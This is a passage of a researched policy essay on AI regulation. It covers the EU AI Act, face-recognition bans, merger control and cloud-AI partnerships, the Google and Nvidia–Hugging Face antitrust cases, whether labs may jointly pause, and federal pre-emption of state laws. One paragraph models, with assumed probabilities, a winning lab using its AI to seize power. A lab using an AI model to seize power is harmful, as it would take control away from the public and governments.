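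The AI Act reduces the burden on individuals because a regulator can act without first finding someone who has been harmed. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people.

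The EU's AI Act allows most systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing, but classes them as high-risk. Their makers will have to test them, check the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A rejected job applicant in Paris can already use discrimination and data-protection law, but the company that made the hiring software does not have to meet the Act's testing rules until December 2027.

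Face-recognition bans are even simpler, since nobody has to prove that a match was wrong. San Francisco passed the first American city ban in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and loosened the ban two years later, when worry about crime had grown. A city ban works only if it also covers searches that other forces run for the city's police and voters keep supporting it.

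Fines have a mixed record as well. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of faces from the internet, more than €90 million. Clearview had no offices in Europe, and the campaign group noyb said in 2025 that the company had ignored the fines. By contrast, Facebook, which couldn't easily leave Illinois, paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law.

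### What competition law can change

Competition law offers Mary Louis very little. Government agencies and companies harmed by a rival bring most of the cases, and they have to prove damage to a market.

Merger control lets an agency challenge a purchase that may substantially reduce competition. American agencies square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A market split equally among five AI laboratories would score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merged, the score would be 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Under guidelines from 2023, the agencies presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so they would presume that this merger is harmful.

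AI companies often form partnerships instead of merging. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they got shares of revenue or profit, some consultation and control rights, and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on their clouds. They also got access to confidential technical and business information. The FTC warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for rivals to get computing power, but it didn't say that anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition regulator counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies. Kirkwood (2025) judged in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that investigations of Nvidia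 around the world had largely stalled.

Separating lines of business would go further. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned a coal mine could overcharge competing mines. Google is in a similar position when it rents computers to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models. A separation rule would make Google choose between renting out computers and selling models.

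Interoperability rules require companies to let their products work with those of rivals, so that a customer can leave without losing her data or rewriting her software. EU law already gives cloud customers a right to switch and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Antitrust Landscape 2025* reports that the EU was considering treating AI companies as "gatekeepers", which have extra duties under its Digital Markets Act.

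A public option gives people an alternative to the companies without breaking them up. California's SB 53, for example, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for researchers. Meredith Whittaker worries about the cloud companies' hold on universities. Such a cluster could weaken that hold, though it would need new chips regularly to stay useful.

The White House sees little need for any of this. Its economic adviser Ryan Baasch said in March that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to at least five leading laboratories that keep overtaking one another. This is good evidence of competition between models, but much weaker evidence of competition in chips, where Nvidia has the largest share, or in the cloud services that those laboratories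 rent.

### Google Search and Hugging Face

The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024, but a year later he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Instead he banned exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data and results with rivals.

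In October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, the judge in the Google search case was worried that the data-sharing measures still weren't ready (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In its brief, the government asks the appeals court to consider stopping Google from paying to be the default search engine (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Rivals and academics argue that the present remedies leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search.

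Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that in September another judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but also refused to order a breakup. In 2025 the FTC lost its attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. American agencies can evidently prove that a technology company has abused a monopoly, but they have had little success persuading judges to break up such a company.

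Competition regulators have a better chance of stopping a deal before it closes. In 2022 Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued and regulators elsewhere objected. Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, is a new test. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Developers use Hugging Face to find and share models. If the site made models easiest to run on Nvidia's chips, few people might use a rival's chip even if it were better. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies.

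Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In late November, The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* described the deal as still under review, and the department has announced no decision.

The review also depends on the reviewers' independence. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, and in November he pressed its board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Reuters found no sign that he was involved in the competition inquiry. A structural critic would still want any settlement made public, because governments can use merger control for purposes that have little to do with competition. China attached seven conditions to Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox and kept two of them confidential. In December 2026 Huang confirmed to senators that Nvidia had accepted a nonpublic condition not to transfer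 critical technology to the United States, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*.

### More rivals or fewer

Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports having fewer competitors, while people who fear concentrated power usually want more. When no team knows anyone's capability and the model's μ is set to 1, merging five teams that are bitter enemies into two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. Under merger guidelines, such a merger would be presumed illegal long before only two teams were left.

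The choice also depends on what the winner does. Suppose a company that wins safely might use its AI to seize power, and that this would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose also that the chance of this is 10% with five laboratories, because the others can resist. Five laboratories then have an 18% chance of a good outcome (a 20% chance of avoiding disaster × a 90% chance that the winner does not seize power). Two laboratories do better unless their winner's chance of seizing power is above 64%. But if losing matters much less to the competitors, with an enmity of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 20% with five laboratories and zero with two. Merging five laboratories into two then makes things worse if the winner's chance of seizing power is above 28%.

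Nobody knows these numbers, so a judge can't use the model to decide whether to break up Google. But in the model, five laboratories with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Changing what owners stand to lose could therefore improve safety as much as merging five laboratories into two, without leaving two companies in charge.

Many competition remedies would also leave the number of laboratories in the race unchanged. If a court separated Google Cloud from Google DeepMind, for example, it would not create a second leading laboratory. Banning cloud companies from investing in model developers might slow the race, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find billions of dollars elsewhere. People in AI safety and structural critics could both support such a ban. They would disagree more about splitting a laboratory in two, or about a public laboratory that tried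 to build the most powerful model.

Competition can also improve safety when customers notice the danger. Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that consumers won't buy a dangerous product, so a company that neglects safety will fall behind. This is plausible for an assistant that deletes people's files, but much less so for a model that helps a customer make a virus, because the customer gets what he wanted and other people suffer.

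### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei asked for government help in coordinating a slower pace partly because American competition law may forbid companies to arrange one themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output.

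A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from competition law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the case of a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of competition law.

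The form of the arrangement therefore matters a great deal.

| What the companies do | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| One pauses on its own, with no understanding between them | Lawful |
| They share technical warnings about attacks | Usually lawful |
| They develop safety tests together, and each sets its own timetable | Probably judged by the rule of reason |
| They sign a contract to stop training if one model fails a test | At risk of being illegal *per se* |
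| They obey a law or government order to stop | Lawful |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) distinguishes a lab's decision to pause on its own from a contract between labs to pause. Even a public offer to pause if others do can raise antitrust concerns. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The FTC has sometimes treated an invitation to collude as illegal even when nobody accepts, though it has never tested that theory on an offer like this one.

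Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that a limit on competition can be lawful if it supports a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have described their plan badly, and could have proposed joint safety protocols with later releases as a side effect. But joint standards can also protect careless companies. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required.

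Several competition officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while also asking for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His predecessor Lina Khan, who disagrees with him on most issues, said existing law can deal with dangerous products. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. But according to Just Security, company lawyers often won't let security researchers contact their counterparts at rivals, because the law isn't clear enough. Both can be true, because a researcher who finds a flaw at midnight can't bring in a lawyer as executives can for a meeting.

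Official guidance would help that researcher. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the guidance as a model but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. A bill from Republican senator Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff would exempt sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As Bloomberg described it, the bill wouldn't cover a pause either. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.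 Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December.

Federal guidance does not stop state attorneys general from suing, or private parties from claiming three times their losses. HSF Kramer's *On the continuing relevance of state antitrust enforcement in the US* (2026) notes that states have already brought competition cases over coal investment and truck makers' compliance with clean-air rules. Companies that wanted to agree on a pause would therefore be safest if Congress passed a law allowing it.

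Congress could instead let the government order the pause. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a power. A middle way is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protect them from competition suits. The government used the act during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

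A public order addresses much of Ferguson's suspicion because the companies don't set its terms. If Congress prefers an exemption, it could require an official at every meeting, published records, an expiry date and a ban on discussing prices or customers, and it could let small developers take part. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The large companies' response to these conditions would show whether they want to slow AI development or keep competitors out.

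### When the tools get in each other's way

The EU's AI Act already contains both rights-based and catastrophe-focused rules. A single agency can also combine approaches. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, and in 2023 it also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid's system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

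Staff and expertise are harder to share. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready, while its rules for general-purpose models began on time in 2025. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model can design a virus can't check welfare software that month. A regulator could publish how many staff and inspections it assigns to each kind of work, so that people harmed by ordinary systems could see whether those systems are always given the lowest priority.

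Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create a sharper conflict. They give customers an alternative to Google or OpenAI, and researchers can examine them without a company's permission. In July 2026, 25 companies including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face asked the American government not to restrict them unduly, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. But once thousands of people have copies, no regulator can recall a model, and users can remove its safeguards. Rights law still works against a landlord who uses an open model to reject tenants, because the court can find the landlord, but it works badly against an anonymous hacker. Governments could reasonably leave most open models alone and require testing before release for the few whose misuse could kill many people.

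### State laws and a national rulebook

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could make the two communities compete over the same bill. A campaigner who mainly fears catastrophe might give up state laws in return for strong national rules on the largest models. For someone fighting biased hiring software, that trade might remove the power to act from the only legislature that has listened to her.

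In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving general laws against fraud and harm to children in place, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). None of this has yet overridden a state law, but a legal threat can evidently be enough to make a state weaken its own. Colorado, which had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI, replaced it in May with a weaker one based on notices. It did so after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband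 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules cost small companies the most. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group projected from its own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia objects even to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

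The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June roughly follows Fiefia's division. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would for three years stop states from regulating how companies build models, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI, and would keep general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Under the draft, Mary Louis could still have sued. But it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which researchers can use to look for the causes of bias. The division between building and using AI therefore does more to protect people after a system has harmed them than to help them prevent the harm.

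Trahan has since proposed that the FRONTIER Act should set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stronger ones in force. It isn't always obvious which law is stronger. The June draft required audits every six months, while Illinois requires them every year. If a state required yearly audits but published more of the results, a judge would have to decide whether frequency or openness protects people better.
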